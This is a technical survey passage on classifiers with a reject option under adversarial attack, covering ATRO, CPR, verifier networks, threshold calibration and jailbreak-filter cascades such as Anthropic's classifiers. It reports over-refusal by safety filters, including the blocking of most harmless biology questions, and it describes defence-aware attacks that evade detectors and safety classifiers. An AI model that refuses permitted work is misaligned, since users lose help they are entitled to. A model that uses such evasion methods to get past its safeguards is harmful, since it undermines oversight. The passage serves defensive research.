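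CCAT's reported error rates may also be too low. On SVHN, the best single attack run produced an error of only 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image over all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the best single run already reached 52.1%, close to the final 56.0%. CCAT's larger gap suggests that more attacks would find more errors. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) did find more, using stronger attacks at almost the same budget. It measured robust risk with rejection, which counts refused clean images as failures. On SVHN, this risk was 54.7% for CCAT and 53.9% for adversarial training with a confidence threshold, and on CIFAR-10 it was 72.3% and 50.0%.

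### Training a classifier and a rejector together

Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, let the attacker loose on the two-function system of Cortes and her co-authors, in which the sign of f gives one of two classes and a positive r means "accept". Their loss on an image x with label y is

max over x′ within ε of x of [ 1{y·f(x′) ≤ 0 and r(x′) > 0} + c · 1{r(x′) ≤ 0} ].

The attacker gains 1 when the rejector accepts a wrong prediction and c when it refuses the input. The penalty for refusing an attacked image is therefore the same as for refusing a clean one, which discourages the rejector from refusing everything that looks altered.

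Since this loss consists of flat steps, Kato and colleagues train on a surrogate with slopes:

max over x′ of max( 1 + (α/2)(r(x′) − y·f(x′)), c(1 − β·r(x′)), 0 ),

where α and β are positive constants. The loss reaches zero only if r is at least 1/β and y·f exceeds r by at least 2/α. In other words, the rejector has to accept clearly, and the classifier has to be right by a wider margin than the rejector's own score. For linear functions, the worst change to a score is exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training needs no search. Neural networks need PGD or a similar method.

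On Australian, a small standard dataset, Kato and colleagues trained with an attack budget of 0.001 and attacked with 0.01. Adversarial training without a reject option had an error rate of 23.7%. A rejector trained only on clean data refused nothing and had an error rate of 49.2%. ATRO with c = 0.2 had an error rate of 13.1% and refused 15.1% of the inputs. If each refusal counts as 0.2 of an error, ATRO's average loss is at most 16.1%, well below the 23.7% for adversarial training alone. With an attack budget of 0.1, all of these methods had an error rate of 55.3%, and none of the rejectors refused anything.

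Kato and colleagues also trained networks to tell aeroplanes from the other images in CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ATRO had an error rate of 16.7%, compared with 32.7% for the network trained without attacks. ATRO also rejected slightly fewer images (3.8% compared with 4.1%), so the improvement must have come mainly from a more robust classifier. They did not include an adversarially trained network without a rejector in this comparison, so it is unclear how much the reject option added.

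ATRO's theory covers only two classes, and Mao's results showed that extending such losses to more classes is difficult. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Tianyu Pang and colleagues adapted ATRO to all ten CIFAR-10 classes for comparison. Against perturbations of size 8/255, the adapted ATRO correctly classified 36.0% of the attacked images it accepted, while a plain confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network achieved 57.3%.

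### Predicting the true confidence

Pang and colleagues' own method starts from true confidence, a score that no real system can calculate. True confidence is the probability the network gives to the *correct* class, while ordinary confidence is the probability it gives to its *predicted* class. If the network gives an attacked "7" a probability of 0.97 for "1" and 0.02 for "7", its confidence is 0.97 and its true confidence is 0.02.

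An experiment to measure how much such a score could help used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with ten PGD steps. The table shows the network's accuracy on accepted images when the threshold is set to reject at most 5% of the images the network classifies correctly.

| Rejection score | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None (every image accepted) | 82.67% | 53.58% |
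| Confidence | 87.39% | 57.23% |
| True confidence | 96.55% | 88.75% |

True confidence is an oracle because calculating it requires the right label, and a system that had the label would not need a classifier. Pang and colleagues therefore train a small extra network A to estimate it. They multiply A's output, which lies between 0 and 1, by the confidence:

rectified confidence = confidence(x) · A(x).

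Ideally A equals true confidence divided by confidence. That is 1 when the prediction is right and about 0.02 for the attacked "7". The classifier and A share most of their layers and train together on

min E [ L(x*, y) + BCE( confidence(x*) · A(x*), true confidence(x*) ) ],

where x* is the attacked image and L is the loss used in adversarial training. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is smallest when the two values match.

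This method can score at most 88.75%, because a perfect A would reproduce true confidence exactly. Someone who knew the labels could reject every wrong answer and reach 100%. True confidence falls short of that because adversarially trained networks give many right answers with low confidence, so the threshold has to be low. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, an image of a 7 that gets 0.40 for "1" and 0.35 for "7" would pass even though the prediction is wrong.

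A second threshold, on confidence, removes such cases. When confidence is above ½, true confidence is above ½ if the answer is right and below ½ if it is wrong, because the probabilities add up to 1. Pang and colleagues prove that the same holds for rectified confidence if A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), which is 0.53 for ξ = 0.1. The theorem doesn't cover images on which A is off by more than ξ/2. An attacker can search for such images, and nobody can check A's error on a new image without its label.

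In practice, the trained score achieved little of the possible gain. Under the ten-step attack, rectified confidence reached 58.39%, about one point above ordinary confidence and 30 points below true confidence.

Pang and colleagues tested five defence-aware attack objectives that fool the classifier and raise the score used to accept inputs, and their method still did better than the alternatives. In another test, fooling both parts took an ℓ∞ change about 2.6 times as large as fooling the classifier alone, but an attack counted as successful only if its score exceeded the median score of the training images. A threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified images is much easier to pass, so an attacker facing it would need a smaller change. Under Chen and colleagues' stronger attacks, the method had a robust risk of 51.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than the 50.0% for plain confidence.

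### Charging more for refusing small changes

Robust risk with rejection does not penalize a classifier for refusing an altered image, however small the change. Chen and colleagues object that refusals can cause problems. If a self-driving car refuses to read a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. They found that CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean MNIST digits, but that for 99.30% of the digits it rejected at least one version altered by no more than 0.02 per pixel. This happens because CCAT, with a training budget of 0.3, trains the classifier to give a confidence of only about 0.55 at that distance.

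Their alternative, stratified rejection, makes the cost of a refusal depend on the size of the change. The total robust loss is

E [ max over x′ within ε of x of max( 1{f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}}, 1{f(x′) = ⊥} · ℓ(d(x, x′)) ) ],

where ⊥ again means a rejection and ℓ gives its cost at distance d. A step function charges 1 up to a chosen distance and nothing beyond it. A ramp, (1 − d/ε)ᵗ, falls gradually. With t = 2, a refusal costs 1 on a clean image, 0.56 after a quarter of the permitted change and 0.25 after half.

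Their system, called CPR, adds a test-time check to an adversarially trained classifier. For each image, it runs ten PGD steps to search for a nearby image that the classifier would label differently, and it rejects the original image if it finds one. This is a fast approximation of Tramèr's method for building a detector from a classifier, but with a smaller search radius, about 1.4/255 on CIFAR-10, so that it rejects few clean images.

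A simple example shows how this can satisfy both demands. Suppose every clean image is at least 0.75ε from the class boundary, and the system rejects images less than 0.25ε from it. If an attacker changes an image by up to 0.5ε, the system still accepts it and classifies it correctly. To make the system accept a wrong answer, the attacker must move the image at least 0.75ε to the boundary and another 0.25ε past it, which uses the whole budget of ε. Without the reject option, an attacker with the same budget could fool the classifier on every image less than ε from the boundary.

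The attacks on CPR had to get past the check as well as fool the classifier. The most effective attack searched for an image that the classifier confidently mislabels and still mislabels after the system's own ten-step search for a change in its answer. This attack lowered CPR's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 57.4%, compared with 60.7% under an ordinary automated attack.

Chen and colleagues combined several attacks for their final comparison. The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent, with thresholds that reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images. The first numeric column is the ordinary robust risk with rejection.

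| Method | Refusing altered images is free | Refusal costs 1 for changes up to 0.4/255 | Ramp with t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| CCAT | 72.3 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Rectified confidence | 51.2 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| CPR | 43.3 | 43.3 | 44.3 |

CCAT fails completely once refusing slightly altered inputs counts as an error. The step in the middle column is a harsh test, since 0.4/255 is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so an attacker could not save the altered picture in that format. The MNIST test is fairer because 0.02 is about five levels. CPR lost almost nothing when refusals were penalized more heavily, but it needs ten extra forward and backward passes through the network for each image.

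### A second network that checks the first

All these methods train or replace the classifier itself, which usually makes it less accurate on clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. For each training image x with label y, the method picks a wrong class r and uses seven PGD steps to look for an altered image u that minimises

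CE(f(u), r) − CE(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r).

Here f is the classifier, g is the verifier and CE is cross-entropy, which is low when a network gives the stated class a high probability. The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong class, and the second pushes the verifier away from the right one. G measures how much the classifier's internal activity on u differs from the activation signature of class r, which is Vashagh and Razavi-Far's term for the classifier's usual activity on genuine images of that class. They build the signature from up to 256 internal values that best separate genuine images of the class from attacked images made to pass for it.

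The verifier then learns to recover the right label from the altered image x̃ by minimising

CE(g(x), y) + 1.5 · CE(g(x̃), y) + 0.5 · KL(f(x) ‖ g(x)).

The first two terms use slightly softened labels. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the verifier for differing from the classifier on clean images. As the verifier improves, the attack has to find new examples that fool it.

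At inference time, the classifier predicts a class and the verifier assigns that class a probability. The suspicion score is 1 minus this probability. If the classifier predicts "truck" and the verifier assigns "truck" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set so that 5% of clean calibration images with that prediction score above it. This stage doesn't use the signatures, so each image needs only one pass through each network.

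The classifier kept its 93.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the system refused 5.6% of them. It refused 5.1% on SVHN and 5.3% on STL-10, a smaller collection of larger photographs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked both networks at once with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and kept 1,000 altered images on which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen class. On CIFAR-10, ROC AUC was 79.1%, and the TPR was 38.8% at an FPR of 5%. With the class-specific thresholds, the system accepted 57.2% of the attacks and refused 42.8%. This refusal rate is higher than the 38.8% TPR, probably because the system also refused slightly more than 5% of clean images with those thresholds.

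More than half of the successful attacks on the classifier also got past the verifier. By a rough calculation, the system would resist the attack on about 40% of CIFAR-10 images (93% × 43%), compared with 50% for the adversarially trained classifier with a confidence threshold in Chen and colleagues' tests. The real gap may be larger, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attacker had to reach one particular wrong class, while Chen and colleagues' attacker could use any wrong class. The advantage of using the verifier is that the classifier is more accurate on clean images.

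### Untrained scores under direct attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four simpler detectors, each with an attack aimed at its own score. The energy score combines all the logits instead of using only the largest probability. The activation detector is a simple statistical model that reads the classifier's internal values. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Detector | ROC AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | Attacks accepted |
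|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Softmax confidence | 2.7% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Energy | 1.9% | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Activation detector | 3.0% | 0.0% | 98.0% |

A random score would have an AUC of 50%. An AUC of 2.7% means that a randomly chosen attacked image would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one only 2.7% of the time. The attacks had made the attacked images look more normal than clean ones. Reversing the rule would not help, because an attacker who knew about the reversal could stop once the image's score was ordinary.

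In an ablation on CIFAR-10, the verifier's AUC fell from 81.7% to 1.0% without training on attacks, and it accepted 99.8% of the attacks. However, the four simpler detectors all relied on a classifier that had never been trained on attacks. The comparison doesn't include the confidence of an adversarially trained network, which would have been a harder baseline.

The activation signatures made detection worse. Without them, AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.1% to 83.2%, and the share of accepted attacks fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. On SVHN, AUC rose from 80.5% to 85.5%. One possible reason is that the signature term adds an objective to the training attack, which makes the attack weaker against the verifier. The simpler version without signatures looks better even though the signatures made the verifier more accurate on clean images, because the user never sees the verifier's answer and the thresholds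 keep the FPR near 5% either way.

### Attacks of a type not used in training

The verifier did about equally well against two attacks not used in training, with TPRs of 38.6% and 39.0% on CIFAR-10. But both attacks had the same ℓ∞ budget as in training, 8/255, and differed only in how they searched for the change.

A different kind of change defeated it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a method based on Carlini and Wagner's attack, with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0:

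| Dataset | ROC AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.5% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 71.5% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 87.9% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, refusing 5% of all images at random would have caught more attacks.

The size of the change may matter as much as its type. Altering all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.7, so the new budget was much larger than any in training. If the networks used the 96 × 96 pixel STL-10 photographs at full size, the corresponding distance would be 5.2, and the new attack would be smaller than those in training. That could explain why the verifier did well on STL-10.

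CCAT's gains carried over to ℓ2 attacks better than adversarial training's did. The verifier learns to give the right label on attacked images, as in adversarial training, so it may share the weakness that Stutz and colleagues described and learn nothing useful about how to handle attacks outside the training budget.

### Other methods from 2026

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) found in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* that better adversarial training often doesn't produce better rejection. On CIFAR-10, one newer method raised accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, from 68.05% to 69.90%, but its confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Under attack, three strong methods could answer only 18% to 26% of images if at most 5% of those answers could be wrong.

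Their own method, EV-AT, makes the network output an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives a vector α, and dividing α by its sum gives the class probabilities. The rejection score is the entropy of these probabilities. Training minimises

E [ L_EV(α, y) + β · D(log α, log α′) ],

where α′ comes from the attacked image. The first term rewards evidence for the right class on clean images and discourages evidence for wrong ones. D measures how far the attack shifts the evidence, and the training attack searches for the change that shifts it most. Average accuracy rose to 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best-balanced earlier method, and the ranking of right and wrong answers improved as well.

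The main tests of EV-AT used PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks. Neither is designed to get past the rejection threshold, and AutoAttack is a particularly lenient test of a rejector. When Pang and colleagues used AutoAttack on their system, accuracy on accepted images was 84.3%, compared with 58.2% under a long PGD attack that also didn't target the rejector. EV-AT also beat the strongest earlier method under PGD, which is better evidence than the AutoAttack results, but a defence-aware attack on the entropy score could still reduce the gain.

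Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, deal with a practical problem. A detector that reads a network's internal features stops working when the operator replaces the network. Their method keeps most of the detector and trains a small adapter for the new network. Over three datasets, the average AUC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for detectors trained from scratch. The tests did use defence-aware attacks, which maximise

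L(f(x + δ), y) − BCE(detector(x + δ), "clean").

This result is hard to reconcile with the collapse of the verifier when it had no defence-aware training, since *GraphRectify* trains its detector only on attacks aimed at the classifier. The attacks used to test the detector may have been too weak. AUC was 0.836 against the simplest attack, which takes a single step, so it must have averaged about 0.89 against the other three, which take 20 to 100 steps, although a longer search should evade a detector at least as well as a single step. The attacks also always gave both goals equal weight, and a different balance might have evaded the detector more often.

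*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on the responses of models that match images with text. A detector trained only on PGD examples also worked well on several other attacks. The paper tests defence-aware attacks separately. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) certifies detection using a limit on how fast a classifier's output can change. Its detector catches almost all attacks within a limited ℓ2 budget but misses some larger ones.

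## Setting the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate

Researchers usually compare rejectors at a fixed FPR, such as 1%, 5% or 10%. Operators often set an FPR limit too when they can't assign refusals a cost, as Chow's rule requires. Both need a way to find the threshold that produces a given rate.

### The quantile rule

The standard procedure needs only clean inputs, with no labels and no attacks:

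1. Set aside n clean inputs that played no part in training the classifier or the rejector.
2. Run the system on them and record each score.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set θ to the score whose rank matches the target rate.

With 1,000 inputs and a 5% target, θ is the 50th-lowest score, and the system rejects everything below it. A new clean input's score can fall in any of 1,001 places among the sorted scores, counting the two ends. If there are no ties, each place is equally likely. Fifty of them lie below θ, so the system rejects the new input with probability 50/1,001, just under 5%. If suspicious inputs get high scores instead of low ones, the operator counts down from the highest score.

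### How far the true rate can be from the target

That 5% is an average over all the sets of 1,000 inputs the operator might have collected. The threshold from the set actually collected will be somewhat too high or too low.

The ideal threshold for a 5% false-positive rate (FPR) is the score that exactly 5% of all clean inputs fall below. Among 1,000 clean calibration inputs, the number below that score follows a binomial distribution with mean 50 and variance 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47.5, so its standard deviation is 6.9. A threshold set from those inputs is therefore typically off by about seven ranks. Each rank changes the FPR by about 0.1 percentage points, so the standard deviation of the true FPR is about 0.7 points.

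To get the exact distribution of the true FPR, we can replace each score with the share of clean inputs that score lower. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true FPR is the 50th-lowest of 1,000 such random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives its variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the target FPR. Here the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,002) = 0.69 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets would give a true FPR between 3.7% and 6.4%.

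*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration inputs for most purposes. With a 10% target, this typically gives a true rate between 8% and 12%. The same number of inputs is less adequate for strict targets. At a 1% target, the standard deviation of the true rate is 0.31 percentage points, almost a third of the target, and at 0.1% it is as large as the target.

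The FPR measured after setting the threshold also has sampling error. For example, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier refused slightly more clean images than its 5% target on all three datasets. Each run tested 2,000 clean images, so the measured rate has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, and the results are compatible with a correct threshold.

### Limiting the false-positive rate with high confidence

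About half the time, the quantile rule sets a threshold whose true false-positive rate exceeds the target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* on 1,000 simulated datasets with a 5% target, and cross-validation did no better.

Setting a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate (FPR) is a form of Neyman–Pearson classification, which keeps one type of error below a limit and makes the other as rare as possible. For a rejector, this means catching as many attacks as possible while keeping the FPR at or below α. Raising the threshold θ can only add rejections, so the best choice is the highest θ that meets this limit.

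Suppose θ is the k-th lowest calibration score. The true FPR exceeds α only if fewer than k calibration inputs came from the lowest-scoring share α of all clean inputs. The probability of this is

Σ (from j = 0 to k − 1) C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

The operator picks the largest k for which this sum is at most δ, the accepted risk of breaking the limit.

The most cautious choice is k = 1, which puts the threshold at the lowest score and accepts every calibration input. The sum is then (1 − α)ⁿ, the chance that none of the n inputs came from the lowest-scoring share α. To be 95% sure that the FPR is at most 1%, the operator needs

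0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

So the operator needs at least 299 clean inputs, and with exactly 299 the system must accept them all. With fewer, even setting the threshold at the lowest score is not safe enough. A limit of 5% requires only 59 inputs, while a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

The minimum sample is wasteful, because the system ends up rejecting far less than the limit allows. For a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the formula gives:

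| Clean calibration inputs | Most the system may reject | Average true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% |

Keeping the average FPR below the limit reduces the number of detections. With a 5% limit and 1,000 inputs, the threshold has to be the 39th-lowest score instead of the 50th, and the average FPR is 3.9%. If clean and attacked inputs scored like the two classes in Tong and colleagues' simulation, the TPR would fall from 64% to 59%.

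The procedure works with any score, and researchers still use it. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets both α and δ to 10% by default, which requires only 22 inputs. The guarantee covers only the FPR. The number of attacks the system catches depends on the score and the attacker.

### Conformal prediction with a reject option

Limiting the FPR does not determine how often accepted answers are wrong. Conformal prediction addresses that error rate by returning a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − ε. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use it to build a reject option for binary classification.

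For a new input, the method tries each label in turn and measures how strange the input would be as an example of that class. To get the label's p-value, it counts the calibration examples that are at least as strange, adds one, and divides by n + 1, where n is the total number of calibration examples. If 29 of 1,000 calibration examples are at least as strange, the p-value is 30/1,001, or about 3%. The method drops every label whose p-value is at most ε.

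If only one label is left, the system returns it. The system rejects the input if both labels are left, because the input is ambiguous, or if neither is left, because the input is unlike the examples of either class. One procedure therefore covers the two reasons for rejection that Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish.

The true label is missing from a share ε of the sets. An empty set always misses it and a set with both labels never does, so the remaining errors must fall on the single-label answers. Their error rate is

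(ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

Suppose ε is 5% and 1,000 inputs give 20 empty sets, 900 single labels and 80 pairs. About 50 sets miss the true label, including the 20 empty ones, so about 30 of the 900 single labels are wrong, or 3.3%. With no empty sets and 100 pairs, all 50 misses would be among the 900 single labels, an error rate of 5.6%, above ε. An operator who treats ε as the error rate for single labels can therefore underestimate that rate.

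The operator also can't choose the rejection rate freely. On qsar-biodeg, a dataset of 1,055 chemicals, a simple nearest-neighbour version gave a single label to at most about 40% of inputs at any setting of ε and rejected the rest.

As with the quantile rule, the 5% is an average over calibration sets. For a firmer guarantee, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues subtract √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) from ε. With 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, an operator who wants at most 5% of sets to miss the true label must run the method at 1.1%. The binomial calculation in the previous section would allow about 3.9% for the same confidence, so this correction is much stricter than it needs to be. (Their bound on the error rate of single-label answers also uses the reduced ε, but the guarantee it rests on supports only the original one.)

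These guarantees assume that the calibration examples and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the combined sequence is equally likely. This is slightly weaker than Tong and colleagues' assumption that the inputs in each class are independent draws from one distribution. Attacked inputs do not resemble the calibration examples, so they break exchangeability, and the guarantee on wrong answers then fails. The limit on the FPR still holds as long as the calibration set contains no attacked inputs, because it concerns only clean inputs.

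### Thresholds for each class or group

A system can meet an overall false-positive target and still reject some groups far too often. For example, a voice-controlled robotic arm might get 90% of its clean commands from workers with one accent and 10% from workers with another. If it rejects 4% of the first group's clean commands and 14% of the second group's, its overall false-positive rate is 5%.

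The remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Mondrian conformal prediction does this, and its guarantee holds within each category. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the example of diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, where the categories could be sex or age. The operator can estimate the error rate of the system's answers in each such category by counting the empty and single-label prediction sets. This is impossible when the categories are based on the true diagnosis, because nobody knows the diagnosis when the system answers.

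Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each class but use a common one when a class has fewer than 20 calibration images. Even 20 is very few, because at a 5% target, the true FPR for a class with 20 images has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the target.

Separate thresholds multiply the data needed. With ten groups, being 95% sure of a 1% limit in each takes 299 clean inputs per group, or 2,990 in total. To be 95% sure that all ten limits hold, an operator can divide δ by ten, which raises the requirement to 528 per group, or 5,280 in total. Equal false-positive rates don't make the groups equally safe, because an attacker who can choose which wrong class to target will prefer one whose threshold is easy to pass.

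### When clean inputs change

A threshold that was correct when it was set can become wrong without any attack, and the resulting error can be much larger than sampling error. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors for jailbreaks, prompts written to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. A false positive here is a harmless prompt that the detector flags. The researchers set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then tested them on harmless prompts from real users.

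For a detector called MTK, which compares a model's internal activity on a prompt with its activity on known harmless and malicious prompts, the FPR rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. With 200 calibration prompts, sampling error has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, so it can't explain the rise. Recalibrating on real users' prompts controlled the FPR better, but the detectors then missed many attacks of certain types. Their high detection rates at the old threshold had depended partly on refusing too many harmless prompts.

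Calibrating on training data can cause a similar failure. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) reports tests on images, text and documents in which detectors of unfamiliar inputs, calibrated on training data for a 10% FPR, averaged 19.4% on test data. The test features were spread out differently from the training features, and shifting their averages back did not reduce the excess.

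The FPR at a fixed threshold can change even when the inputs don't. Some detectors score the internal activations of a language model, so an update to that model changes their scores. If an update added 0.1 to every score, the ranking of inputs and the ROC AUC would stay the same, but a fixed threshold would accept inputs it used to reject. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes ways to repair the FPR in such cases without labels. One of them leaves the detector unchanged and re-estimates the statistics used to standardise the activations.

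When attacks are rare, the operator can watch for drift by counting rejections. If the FPR doubles from 5% to 10%, the expected number of rejections in 500 inputs rises from 25 to 50, an increase of about five standard deviations. The count is ambiguous when attacks may be common, because extra rejections could come from a change in the clean inputs or from more attacks.

Balachandran proved that this ambiguity limits every method that works without labels. Suppose 5% of the inputs are foreign and look exactly like the strangest 10% of the clean ones. Together, these strange-looking inputs make up 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14.5% of the stream. The whole stream could also be clean data that has drifted, so a method that guarantees an FPR of at most 10% can reject at most 10% of the stream. Because it can't distinguish the foreign inputs from the clean ones that look like them, it catches at most 10/14.5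 = 69% of the foreign inputs.

Labels help, but recalibration can greatly reduce how many requests a system answers. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested guarantees on the share of accepted answers that are right. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the traffic, this share fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data with the exact new proportions restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. A change in the right answers themselves was harder to correct. At 5% severity, recalibrating with fresh labels brought the share back to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage, and at 10% the recalibrated system refused every request.

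### One million inputs and 100 attacks

Even a perfectly calibrated threshold produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 40%:

| | Inputs | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Attacked | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Only one rejection in 251 is an attack. The FPR would have to be 0.004% for half of the rejections to be attacks at the same TPR. Calibrating the threshold for a rate that low takes tens of thousands of clean inputs.

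A TPR of 40% at an FPR of 1% is also better than some recent detectors achieve against an attacker who knows how they work. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier caught 38.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 5%, but only 21.5% at 1%. On the million inputs, the 5% setting would catch about 17 more attacks and reject about 40,000 more clean inputs, or about 2,300 for each extra attack caught. That is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than 2,300 false rejections, which could be true for a system that guards against weapons but probably not for one that sorts personal photographs.

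### What happens to a rejected input

The number of rejections an operator can tolerate depends on what the system does with rejected inputs. If people review all 10,039 of them and spend two minutes on each, the work takes about 335 hours, or more than eight hours for every attack caught. The 9,999 clean inputs among them then get an answer, but late.

Sending rejected inputs to a second model takes fewer resources. If this model wrongly rejects 1% of the clean inputs it receives and catches 90% of the attacks, about 100 clean inputs and 36 attacks remain rejected. This assumes that the two models make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they were trained on the same data. The second model also can't catch the 60 attacks that the first one accepted, so the first threshold should be strict.

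Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published figures for such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The system is a filter against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear classifier that needs little compute scores Claude's internal activity during every exchange. When that score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses.

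The researchers ran the filter in the background on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. If almost all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, and it may be lower because some of the flagged queries may have been real attempts at misuse. Hired testers spent 1,736 hours trying to get past the system. They found one serious failure, and none of them found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

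An earlier version had refused 0.38% of production traffic in its original tests. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for a system of the same design, so much of the apparent improvement may come from different thresholds or traffic. They had set that system, and another with a single classifier, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The single-classifier system refused 0.038% of production traffic. WildChat evidently contained more borderline material than Claude's ordinary traffic, so the filters were more lenient than planned, the reverse of what happened to MTK.

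A cascade can also pass only the uncertain cases to the next model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds on the first model's score and controls the amount of extra computation by adjusting the share of inputs that falls between them.

A third option is to answer with a less capable model. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity or biology, for example, an older model answers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards were deliberately cautious and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries, because one session can contain many requests. With 20 requests per session, a rate of about 0.26% per request would trigger the safeguards in 5% of sessions.

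The fallback gives users a weaker answer instead of an outright refusal, but it also made the model difficult to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or sent them to the older model.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and accepted that many of them would be harmless. In August it wrote more detailed rules for the classifier and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Unlike moving a threshold, retraining can make a classifier better at separating harmless from dangerous requests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests but gives no rate, so it is unclear how much of the reduction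 came from better separation rather than greater leniency.

Plain refusal needs no staff and no second model, but it leaves the user to solve the problem. Someone who has turned off automatic switching in Claude can edit the message and try again, or send it to a weaker model. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of being caught, at least one of two attempts would get through 84% of the time.

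Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, to make coordinated attacks more expensive. It charges for these blocked requests only in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, such as biology. If it blocks a harmless biology question by mistake, the user may have to pay for the refusal.

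## Measuring the trade-off: ROC area, partial area and the area under the false-positive curve

Two of the areas researchers use to compare rejectors over many thresholds have confusingly similar names. ROC AUC measures how well a score separates attacked inputs from clean ones. AUC_FPR, which does not involve attacks, is the rate at which a system rejects clean inputs, averaged over its thresholds.

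### ROC AUC

Write s for the support score of an input. The system rejects the input if s is below the threshold θ, so

FPR(θ) = P(s < θ) for clean inputs, and TPR(θ) = P(s < θ) for attacked inputs.

As θ rises, both rates climb from 0 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR along the way, and the area under it is

ROC AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR d(FPR) = P(s_attacked < s_clean) + ½ P(s_attacked = s_clean).

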